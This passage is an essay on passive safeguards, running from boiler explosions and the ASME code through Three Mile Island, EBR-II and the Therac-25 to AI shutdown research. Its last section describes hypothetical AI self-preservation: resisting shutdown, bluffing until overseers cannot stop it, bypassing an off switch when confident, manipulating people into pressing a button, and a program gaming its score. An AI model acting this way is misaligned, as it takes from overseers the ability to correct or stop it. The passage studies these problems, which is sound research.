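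ASME gives 80 psi as a typical pressure for 1890. If the steel broke at 55,000 psi, then by the stress formula a boiler of this size would hold 80 psi until such a crack was six-sevenths of the way through, with about a twentieth of an inch of metal left. Repeating the maker's test at 150 psi would have burst the seam only if less than a tenth of an inch remained. A badly cracked boiler could therefore pass a pressure test, although bending and the rivet holes, which the calculation ignores, would make the seam fail sooner.

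Hartford had an obvious interest in calling the crack undetectable, but the five experts at the inquest, including two state inspectors, agreed that no known test would have found it. National Board Bulletin's *South Carolina Boiler Safety Act* (2005), which also marks the disaster's centenary, gives another explanation, that the boiler overheated, and adds that the chief engineer had distrusted it and used it reluctantly. The unmelted plug counts against overheating from low water. The engineer may have had good reason for his distrust, but he died in the explosion and could not explain it.

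The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible, but said that the moral responsibility lay with whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler. Boiler specialists had known for years that these boilers were prone to hidden cracks, but factories went on using them. In December 1897 *American Machinist* had reported the death of a Hartford inspector in an explosion, and reprinted part of an article on the cracks that *The Locomotive* had already published twice.

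Neither the safety valve nor the fusible plug could prevent the crack, and inspectors could not see it. The remedy was to build the seam differently. Hartford could have refused to insure lap-joint boilers, but owners could have switched insurers or gone uninsured. Only a rule that applied to every maker and owner could eliminate the design.

### The Massachusetts rules and Morewood Lake

A second shoe factory explosion, at Lynn in December 1906, killed one person and prompted the new governor to demand action. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, a five-man state board wrote the detailed rules and published them in 1908. The first set was only three pages long, and it limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi and gave guidelines for fusible plugs and rivets.

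The new system did not prevent an explosion at the Morewood Lake Ice Company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, on 29 December 1910. The company had bought a second-hand locomotive boiler from a sawmill and used it for two or three weeks a year. A state inspector examined it in the spring of 1910 and, after some changes, allowed it to run at 70 psi. On the first morning of the ice harvest, about 125 men had gathered in and around the boiler house, hoping for work, when the boiler blew to pieces and killed seventeen people.

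Rust had clogged the connection to the pressure gauge, so the gauge read far too low. Witnesses at the inquest said that the safety valve, which was set to open at 80 psi, had been opening when the gauge read only 35 to 40. The engineer concluded that the valve was faulty, took off its cap and tightened the screw that compressed the spring. If the gauge always showed about half the true pressure, a reading of 70 psi would have meant about 140.

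The valve seems to have been working. It was set 10 psi above the permitted pressure, but it was letting steam out. Unlike the men who loaded valves in 1817 to get extra power, the engineer was trying to correct what he took to be a fault, and he wrongly trusted the gauge over the valve. A second valve that he could not adjust, which the parliamentary committee had recommended in 1817, would have opened at its own setting whatever the gauge showed.

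The spring inspection did not protect against a gauge that failed by December. Rust could build up while the boiler stood idle for most of the year, and nobody appears to have tested the gauge before lighting the fire. Massachusetts tightened its rules again after the accident.

### One code for every maker

Boiler makers had asked for common rules well before Brockton. They founded the American Boiler Manufacturers' Association in 1889 to raise standards of material and workmanship, and its committees campaigned unsuccessfully for state inspection laws in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896. Legislators thought inspection would be hard on the makers and buyers of portable boilers for farms and oil wells. Meier observed that "those needing the inspection most opposed it most violently".

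The association then wrote its own specification and adopted it in October 1898. Careful makers had a commercial reason to want a standard, since buyers could not easily tell good plate from bad or a sound boiler from a cheap one. State laws added another reason. Once Massachusetts had its own rules, a maker in Ohio had to meet them to sell there, and he might need a different design for each state that wrote different rules.

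ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write a model code that any state could adopt. Some manufacturers opposed the code's pressure limits, and railway managers wanted separate inspection requirements for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition is dated 1914 but appeared in 1915. ASME describes it as a single book of 114 pages. Volunteers still write the code, and ASME lists manufacturers and users among them.

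For a new boiler, the code set the working pressure with a version of the stress formula:

**working pressure = strength of plate × thickness × joint efficiency ÷ (radius × 5)**

Joint efficiency is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the solid plate's strength. The 5 is the factor of safety, so a sound boiler should burst only at five times its working pressure. A boiler the size of Brockton's, with a plate strength of 55,000 psi and a seam 82% as strong, could run at about 94 psi. The steamboat law of 1871, which limited the stress to a sixth of the plate's strength, would have given almost the same limit for this boiler, but the code took the seam into account directly.

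The code banned lap joints along the length of any shell more than 36 inches across. Makers had to set the plates edge to edge instead and rivet covering strips over the joint inside and out. This kept the shell closer to a true circle and removed the bending that caused hidden cracks. In all but thin plates, makers also had to drill the rivet holes, or punch them undersize and enlarge them with a drill or reamer, because punching damages the metal around a hole.

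Safety valves had to be spring-loaded pop valves. Together they had to release all the steam the boiler could make without letting the pressure rise more than 6% above the permitted maximum. A boiler with a limit of 100 psi could reach 106 psi with its valves blowing. The capacity rule dealt with the old problem of a valve that opened at the right pressure but was too small.

The code applied only in states that adopted it, and inspectors in different states often interpreted it differently. In 1919 state officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to make enforcement uniform. Makers could register each boiler with the board. By 2005 it had more than 38 million registrations on file, most for pressure vessels other than boilers.

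South Carolina did not pass a boiler safety act until 2005, and the governor let it become law without signing it. According to the National Board Bulletin, owners can satisfy the act with an insurance certificate showing that an inspector has approved the boiler. Boilers used solely for farming are exempt from inspection, an exemption that legislators had also wanted in the 1890s.

### How fast deaths fell

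ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding, but its history of the code doesn't include yearly death counts that would show how quickly safety improved. Deaths can't have fallen suddenly, because the new construction rules applied mainly to new boilers. The Brockton boiler was fourteen years old when it exploded, and the one at Morewood Lake had already been used on a locomotive or at a saw mill before the ice company bought it. If boilers typically lasted twenty years, about three-quarters of those in use in 1915 would still have been running in 1920.

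The share of dangerous defects reported by Hartford's inspectors was about 10% in 1906 and 12% in 1915, so it did not fall in the years just before the code. Fitch does not say how many boilers they examined each year, so the figures cannot show whether the average boiler was getting safer. Fitch expected American casualties to fall over the next decade because of liability insurers, new compensation laws and a more philanthropic spirit among employers.

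Most locomotives were uninsured, and Fitch describes their safety record as very poor. A few years before 1916, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways, took control of their design, construction and inspection. Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions within the next year or two. This was an early sign that national rules could reduce explosions, but the period is too short to separate the effect of the rules from ordinary variation.

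## Reactors, software and the conditions for a passive safeguard

Nuclear power stations use relief valves too, but a reactor is harder to make safe than a boiler. Removing the fire from under a boiler stops the heating, but reactor fuel keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction ends, because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. The fuel needs cooling even when the reactor is off, so a valve that lets out too much water can be as dangerous as one that stays shut.

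### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania raised the pressure in a reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened, as it was meant to, but failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The valve depended on a control signal, so it was not passive in the way a lever safety valve is. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), other instruments also gave them inadequate or misleading information.

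Emergency pumps started automatically and sent in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100 because the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure, made them worry that the system would fill completely. But the stuck valve was at the top of that tank, so the level there could rise while the reactor was losing water. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had not cut back the pumps. Instead, the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The engineer at Morewood Lake had made a similar mistake when he trusted a clogged gauge and tightened a working safety valve.

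Babcock & Wilcox, the old boiler firm, made the reactor. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at its plants, and the President's Commission found that the company had not told its customers. In one of these incidents, at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. A company engineer warned in a memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly uncover the core.

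The regulator had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a government study in 1974 had found that small leaks were much more likely. By that study's estimates, American reactors had already run long enough for an accident like this one to be expected.

### The reactor that shut itself down

On 3 April 1986, engineers in Idaho deliberately turned off the cooling of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in two tests, both from full power. The reactor produced 62.5 megawatts of heat, and its core sat in a large pool of liquid sodium, which carried the heat away. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes both tests. In the first, the operators bypassed the automatic shutdown that would normally have followed, then turned off the pumps that drove sodium through the core. In the second, they stopped the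 loop that took heat from the pool to the steam plant.

Both times the reactor shut itself down without damage. Argonne National Laboratory, which ran it, reports that the temperature stabilized near its normal level within ten minutes. As the sodium grew hotter, the core and its supports expanded, so more neutrons escaped without splitting another atom and the chain reaction died away.

The second test allows a simple calculation. Reactor engineers use a unit called the dollar to measure how strongly a change speeds up or slows down a chain reaction. In EBR-II, a fall from full power to zero cooled the fuel, which pushed the reaction up by about 30 cents. Each extra degree Fahrenheit in the sodium entering the core pushed it down by 0.4 cents. The two effects therefore balance at zero power when the sodium is about 75°F hotter than normal (30 ÷ 0.4).

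This worked because the fuel was a uranium alloy, which conducts heat well and so stays fairly close to the sodium's temperature. Uranium oxide conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter inside. When the power drops, oxide fuel cools more and pushes the reaction up more strongly. Planchon and colleagues therefore expect reactors with oxide fuel to respond much less favourably.

The first test also depended on how slowly the pumps stopped. The engineers rebuilt the controls so that the pumps stayed connected to heavy spinning machinery, whose momentum kept them turning for about 95 seconds. With an allowance for uncertainty, the predicted peak temperature of the fuel casing was about 1,475°F for a stop of that length from full power, and about 1,240°F for a stop of 300 seconds. The higher prediction exceeded the usual limit for such events, about 1,320°F, so before the faster test the engineers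 heated fuel in furnaces and in the reactor to find out how long it could withstand higher temperatures.

The expansion of the core protected it against a loss of cooling, but the control system could easily have overpowered this effect if a motor had pulled out a control rod during the test. The engineers therefore disconnected the rod motors but left the rods free to drop in and stop the reaction. They also added a special automatic shutdown in case the core became too hot.

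Critics had objected that nobody could prove this kind of safety by experiment without risking the reactor. The engineers addressed this by running nineteen loss-of-flow tests, starting at a sixth of full power, and comparing measured temperatures with their predictions before each harder test.

Planchon and colleagues call the result inherent safety. Under the IAEA's stricter definition it was passive safety, because the hazardous fuel was still there. Till (1987), in *The Integral Fast Reactor*, contrasts the quiet shutdowns with the Chernobyl disaster 23 days later. Physical feedback protects a reactor only if overheating slows the reaction. At Chernobyl it had the opposite effect, and the power rose as cooling water turned to steam.

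### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six people massive overdoses. The fullest account here is Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*.

The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper ones it fired the beam at a metal target, which produced X-rays. A filter then spread the X-rays evenly but absorbed most of them, so this mode needed about 100 times the beam current. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the beam ran at X-ray strength while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose.

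The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to guard against this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25, where the software that moved the turntable also checked its position.

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the entry and moved quickly through the rest of the form. The screen showed that the beam was ready, but when she started the treatment the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The machine classed the stop as a minor pause and showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. Such pauses were common, so she pressed the key to continue.

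The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. He died five months after the treatment. The sensors had shown an underdose because the beam was too intense for them to measure. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre began using the machine again on 7 April, and a second patient there died after another overdose.

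The Therac-20 had the same programming error, but it injured nobody because its hardware interlocks still worked. The two machines differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is strong evidence that the interlocks mattered.

AECL had confused reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. AECL later changed the design of the switches that sensed the turntable's position and calculated that the machine was now 100,000 times safer. It eventually had to add hardware safeguards.

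Software with no coding errors can still hurt someone if it correctly follows a faulty specification. Leveson and Turner (1993) note in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, for example when the designers overlooked an unusual state of the equipment. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controlled the hardware backups that engineers still used.

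### Leveson's comparison with boilers

Leveson drew the parallel between steam and software in 1992, in a paper that IEEE PSES later reprinted. In her account, valves and fusible plugs worked less well than their designers had hoped because nobody yet understood what happened inside a boiler. She argued that software engineers were in a similar position, inventing new methods and sometimes making them compulsory without testing whether they worked.

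The history of boilers only partly supports her. Ignorance does explain the early trouble with fusible alloys, but the lever valve released steam effectively before anyone had a theory of explosions. Research helped mainly by showing engineers what else they had to control.

Leveson also objects to blaming operators for mistakes that designers made likely. Engineers had assumed that the people running boilers would be capable and conscientious, although many had little training and had good reason to override the safety devices. She cites an Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies, in which crews recovered from 659 equipment or maintenance problems and made only 10 errors. Accident records miss most of these recoveries, so they make operators look worse than they are. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that listed them fell more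 than an hour behind.

Leveson's third argument is against defining safety as the reliability of protection devices, as some standards did, especially in the nuclear industry. She objects that this definition discourages designers from looking for inherent safety, which means removing or reducing the hazard itself. The boiler code's ban on lap joints is a good example of the approach she wanted, since it removed a source of hidden cracks without adding any device.

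Two nuclear shutdown systems show how she thought engineers should use software. Ontario Hydro's system at Darlington in Canada had about 6,000 lines of code, written as simply as possible, so engineers could verify it with mathematical methods as well as ordinary tests. The software checked itself, and separate hardware timers guarded against some software errors. The system planned for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines and 300 to 400 microprocessors, and it handled both normal control of the reactor and emergency shutdown.

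If programmers left one undetected error in every 2,000 lines, Darlington would have 3 and Sizewell 50. Leveson's more serious objection is that Sizewell combined control and shutdown. Reactor designers normally keep the two completely independent, so that a fault in the controls cannot also disable the shutdown system. Darlington's system was still an active safeguard, but its smaller size and separation from the controls gave engineers a much better chance of finding its faults.

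Leveson did not want to hold back computers as Watt had tried to hold back high-pressure steam. She preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor of the 1880s who thought high voltage dangerous. He developed safety devices for it and argued that the companies that led in making them would gain a commercial advantage. His example fits a little awkwardly with her warning against relying on protection devices, although she also stresses simple designs that are safe to begin with.

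### Why two safeguards may be little better than one

Engineers often guard against the failure of one device by adding another. Suppose a safety valve fails to open once in every 100 times it is needed. If two such valves fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each valve's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of springs. The shared cause strikes once in 1,000 demands. Each valve also fails for its own reasons 9 times in 1,000, so the chance that both fail is:

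**0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108, or about once in 930 demands**

The shared cause makes the pair about eleven times as likely to fail as the simple multiplication suggests. It also makes a third valve almost useless if the same cause disables all three:

| Number of valves | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 100 demands | Once in 100 demands |
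| 2 | Once in 10,000 | About once in 930 |
| 3 | Once in 1,000,000 | About once in 1,000 |

Reducing the share of failures with a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth would help far more than adding a third valve. Two valves would then fail together about once in 5,000 demands.

Relief valves at nuclear plants sometimes fail in groups. *Special Inspections* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that eleven valves at the Perry plant in Ohio opened when they should not have, and that three at the Hatch plant in Georgia failed to close. So many similar faults at one plant are more likely to have a common cause than to be separate accidents. The overloaded valve and plugged gauge at the London sugar refinery were an earlier example.

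Software makes independence harder to achieve. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system uses the majority result. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where several copies of a part protect against random breakdowns. But software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, and different teams may make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the task.

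For example, suppose one situation in 100 is difficult, and each program gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Each program then fails once in 200 situations. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in 40,000 situations, but because all their failures fall in the same difficult cases, they fail together once in 400. Leveson cites several experiments and a mathematical analysis that cast doubt on the assumption of independence. Hardware engineers can get closer to independence by combining different kinds of parts, such as electronic and hydraulic ones.

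### Eight conditions

The history of boilers and these later machines suggests eight conditions under which a passive last-line safeguard works well. These conditions come from a handful of technologies, so they are closer to a checklist than a law. Boilers met some of them late or only in part.

1. **One measurable quantity shows the danger.** Boilers met this condition only in part. Steam pressure shows when a sound boiler is close to bursting, but low water needed a second device, and corrosion gave no single signal that a device could act on. At Three Mile Island the operators relied on a water level that did not show how much water covered the fuel.

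2. **Engineers know how that quantity leads to failure.** Boiler makers met this condition late, because they could not set a valve with much confidence until engineers had measured the strength of iron and of riveted seams. At EBR-II, engineers measured how the core responded to small changes in flow and temperature before they turned off the cooling at full power.

3. **The safeguard is simpler than what it guards, and engineers can test it alone.** The lever valve met this condition from the start, since anyone could lift it by hand to see whether it moved. The fusible plug met only half of it. The plug was simple, but the only full test destroyed it, and makers of the Evans guard found that samples of alloy could be misleading. AECL did a little testing of the Therac-25 software on a simulator but tested it mostly as part of the whole machine.

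4. **The safeguard does not act through the system's own controls.** A safety valve gets its force from the steam, whatever the engine is doing. The water supply on early steamboats was less independent of the engine until the doctor pump came into use. The Therac-25 failed this condition badly, since one computer both positioned the equipment and checked it.

5. **The hazard does not adapt to the safeguard.** Steam does not look for a way around a valve, and rust does not attack the valve because it is there. Boilers met this condition as far as the water and metal were concerned, but the people running them did adapt, some by loading the valve to get more power. People can also adapt without meaning any harm. Leveson describes an airline whose maintenance became worse after it introduced a computer program to advise its mechanics, because they stopped making their own decisions. Quality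 recovered when the airline changed the program to give only information, and only on request.

6. **A safe state exists, and the safeguard can reach it in time.** A factory boiler with no fire and no pressure is safe. A steamboat was less simple, because losing all its steam could leave it drifting toward the shore. A reactor must stay cool even after it shuts down, and in EBR-II the natural movement of the sodium helped to carry heat away from the core. For the Therac-25, the safe state was simply to have the beam off. The machine did stop at Tyler, but only after it had delivered the overdose.

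7. **Failures are local and survivable enough to learn from.** Even after an explosion as deadly as the one on the *Sultana*, engineers could still examine other boilers and improve them. Someone also had to collect the evidence and share it. Britain had no national system for this until 1882, so boilers met the condition only in part for most of the century. Even a survivable failure teaches little if the manufacturer keeps it quiet. The physicist at Tyler said AECL told him that it knew of no overexposures, seven months after an accident in Hamilton, Ontario.

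8. **Someone can find tampering and punish it.** Steamboats met this condition late, with the penalties of 1852 and the sealed registers of 1871, and only imperfectly, because explosions often destroyed the evidence. Some overrides are legitimate, so a good system must also distinguish them from tampering. At EBR-II, a key switch controlled the bypass of the normal shutdown, and written procedures stated when the operators could use it and what they must do if the test went wrong.

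## Whether an AI system would act against its own safeguard

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), contrasted the scientist's difficulties with the game player's. Nature is hard to understand, but it does not bluff or change its behaviour when a scientist works it out, as a human opponent may. Wiener noted that a physicist can succeed with one good day among many bad ones, whereas a chess player can lose through one mistake that an alert opponent notices.

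Boiler engineers had to deal with both physical failures and people who tampered with the safeguards. The crack at Brockton escaped the inspectors, but it would have grown in the same place if nobody had inspected the boiler. The men who hung extra weight on valve levers were reacting to the valve, so engineers had to anticipate what they would try next.

An opponent can adapt without having a mind. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on Wiener's ideas, sets out when a machine can learn to beat its designer at a game. All the legal moves must be knowable, a clear rule must score them, and the machine must be able to adjust its play to score higher. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes two researchers who used a program that bred and selected circuit designs to find an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution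 was a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The program kept whatever scored well, without any intention of cheating.

The essay also warns that Wiener's comparison can lead to circular reasoning, because anyone who imagines an opponent that can get around every barrier has already assumed that no safeguard will work.

Three of the conditions that made the safety valve effective might not hold for a capable AI system. The system could adapt to its safeguard, the safeguard might have to act through the system's own controls, and there might be no safe state to return to.

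### From goals to self-preservation

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in 2008, and the main example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most good chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets someone switch it off. It would therefore try to stop its owner from unplugging it, even though nobody had given it a survival instinct.

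By the same reasoning, the robot has grounds to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if it switched to draughts. It also has grounds to acquire more computers and energy. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reports that a nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while some adults at earlier lectures had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

The argument applies only to a system that can foresee its own shutdown and act to prevent it. An ordinary chess program can do neither, because it evaluates only moves on the board. Omohundro also allowed for a remedy, describing these drives as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

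In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers do not know how to reliably counteract an AI system's motives for acting against its safeguards. Developers grow AI models through training rather than designing them part by part. Training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar carries energy, though people later invented sweeteners that carry almost none.

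A model that accepted correction throughout training might likewise have learned something that resembled acceptance only under those conditions. If it could also foresee what its developers would do on finding out, it would have a reason to bluff, like Wiener's human opponent, by behaving well until they could no longer stop it.

This is the strongest form of the argument because it applies even if nobody builds a machine with a single obsessive goal. It still assumes that training leaves the system with some lasting aim that conflicts with shutdown, and that the system is capable enough to pursue it.

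### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses game theory to study when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot aims to benefit a human but is unsure whether an action it is considering would do so. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either press the switch or let it go ahead.

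Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth -20. Turning itself off is worth 0. The expected values are:

**act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-20) = -2**

**turn off: 0**

**wait for a faultless human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6**

The human blocks the action only when it is bad, so the human's decision gives the robot useful information. The robot therefore does best to leave the switch alone and wait for that decision. If the switch worked at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

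Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, the good action goes ahead 90% of the time, which adds 5.4, and the bad one goes ahead 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.8. Waiting is then worth 4.6, still more than acting or turning off. In this example, the human's error rate would have to reach about 43% before the robot did as well by turning itself off.

The result changes if the robot is certain that its action is worth +10. Acting at once gives it 10. Waiting for the human's decision gives it 9 on average if the human wrongly blocks the action one time in ten, so the robot bypasses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of what the human wants has a reason to bypass the switch if the human ever makes a mistake.

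A robot does not have to be completely certain for this to happen. With the same payoffs, the threshold depends on how often the human errs:

| How often the human errs | Confidence above which the robot bypasses the switch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 94.7% |
| 25% | 85.7% |

The calculation uses the robot's confidence, justified or not, so the robot also bypasses the switch when it is wrongly certain, which is when people most need the switch to work.

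Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a very capable system might come to regard adults as poor judges of its plans too, and on some subjects it might be right.

Making the robot as unsure as possible does not solve this, because an underconfident robot gets less done, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might hold, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

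The game covers a single decision in which the human is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot could learn this another way, it might disable the switch first, find out, and then decide. The robot in the game also aims to benefit the human. Omohundro's chess robot would gain nothing from a human's opinion unless that opinion helped it play more chess.

Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection a year earlier. They imagined a machine that had a fixed aim of maximising people's inner satisfaction but was unsure how to achieve it. The machine would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would still resist programmers who wanted to turn it off because it was drugging people. Uncertainty makes a machine open to correction only if the machine is uncertain about the thing its programmers got wrong.

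### Designing a machine that accepts shutdown

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps its creators' attempts to correct it or switch it off. They studied an imaginary machine with a shutdown button and set five requirements. The machine must shut down when someone presses the button. It must have no reason to stop people from pressing the button and no reason to make them press it. Any new system it builds must also shut down when the button is pressed. Until someone presses it, the machine should do its normal work as well as it can.

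It is hard to give a machine a shutdown button without also giving it a reason to prevent or cause the button's use. Suppose the machine expects 50 points from carrying on with its work. If shutting down earns it 30, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns it 70, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 50 removes both reasons, but only until its expected score from working changes.

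Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed a method called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the machine's expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The machine will therefore not give up any of its work to influence whether someone does. Soares and colleagues found two problems with a version of this method.

In the first example, the machine gains 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5 points. But it could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the machine has 10 points. Because the method makes the expected score the same whether or not the button is pressed, that score is now 10 points either way, so the machine builds the arm. A more powerful machine might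 respond to any bad luck by doing something destructive so that people would shut it down.

The other problem concerns the systems that the machine builds. If it writes software for construction equipment, it will not make even a slight extra effort to have that equipment obey the shutdown button. Pressing the button would then stop the machine but not the equipment.

Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the machine would still have a reason to look for actions the penalties did not cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They thought it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Leveson prefers removing a hazard to guarding against it for similar reasons. But in 2015 Soares and colleagues had no design that met all five requirements.

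*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a machine that has no preference about when it shuts down. Thornley treats this as a "third line of defence". Developers would first try to make the machine always do what people want, and then try to make it averse to resisting shutdown. These attempts could fail because developers reward the wrong behaviour, because the machine learns the wrong lesson from the right rewards, or because nobody can check what it has learned. The machine might also start to work against its developers during training.

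Thornley's machine has preferences only between futures of the same length. It might prefer a ten-minute run that earns $100 to one that earns $50, but it has no preference between either of them and an hour-long run that earns $1,000. In practice, this means it chooses between the lengths at random.

People have gaps like this in their preferences too. Someone who cannot choose between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be unable to choose after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. A large enough improvement or flaw in one flavor would lead them to prefer one over the other, but no improvement, however large, would make Thornley's machine prefer a longer run.

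Together with some further conditions, this makes the machine behave as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down. It would not give up anything to delay shutdown, but it would still work hard while it ran. The proof does not depend on the machine having good aims, so it also covers a machine that cares only about making paperclips.

*Towards shutdownable agents* reports a trial of the idea on two small language models. Training lowered the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the models learned to vary their choice. After training, the average probability that a model would accept a disadvantage to influence its shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for the other. These are large reductions for a first attempt, but the remaining probabilities are far too high for a last-line safeguard. One of the models also became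 reluctant to change its shutdown time even when changing it was better in every respect.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the loss in performance. Suppose a machine can collect one coin in a short run or 100 coins in a longer one. An ordinary machine chooses the longer run, while Thornley's machine picks each run half the time and averages 50.5 coins. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit. *Towards shutdownable agents* found that some simpler trained agents were more useful than ordinary ones, but its measure of usefulness compares each run only with the best run of the same length, so it leaves out the loss Thorstad describes.

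*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) makes a more drastic proposal, to give a machine the goal of being shut down. If the machine worked out how to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off. This is a little like a fusible plug, which melts because of the same heat that endangers the boiler. The main objection, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that such a machine might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not very serious.

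A fusible plug is separate from the fire, but these designs all rely on the same system that produces the dangerous behaviour to stop it, as the Therac-25 did. A training error that gave a model a harmful aim might also make it less willing to stop, which would be a common-cause failure.

A circuit breaker on the power supply is separate from the model. But it is an active safeguard, so a person has to operate it, and a capable model could influence that person. Such a switch is therefore more dependable if the model is not inclined to interfere with it.

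### Locks, laws and training

Boilers became safe despite resistance. Lawmakers and inspectors used locks, penalties and the loss of licences against tampering, which probably became rarer, at least on insured boilers.

A lock on a safety valve only had to withstand what a man in a boiler room could do to it, but a software lock might have to withstand an AI system that is better at finding flaws in software than the people who wrote the lock. An engineer who tampered with a valve also risked injury, prison or losing his job. A model has no licence that lawmakers could revoke, although they can punish its developer or operator.

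In another respect, developers have more control over their models than steamboat companies had over their engineers. They can train a model's dispositions, test it thousands of times before release and withdraw it if they don't like the results.

Thorstad argues that the case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown has gaps. Staying switched on helps with almost any single goal, but a trained system may have many goals, including respect for what people want. A catastrophe would also make many goals harder to achieve. Anyone claiming that a system about to cause a catastrophe would resist shutdown would have to show that it gave little weight to human welfare, or that its other aims outweighed that concern.

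Thorstad makes a similar point about a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. Under the theorem's assumptions, a machine that prefers the outcome it expects from staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. One assumption is that the machine cares only about the results of interfering with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. But a request to stop is evidence that carrying on might be dangerous, and a machine that respects people's wishes has a further reason to obey.

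Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Thorstad writes that the dog "does not always do what I want, but he will not eat me".

Researchers also disagree about how well training carries over to new situations. In a 2023 paper that Thorstad discusses, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Most of those goals would favour some other option in a new situation where shutdown is only one of many. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson for each thing that could be stolen, and AI models also apply general ideas to cases they have not seen before.

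*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Knowing what most possible goals would favour is little help in working out which goals a particular system has.

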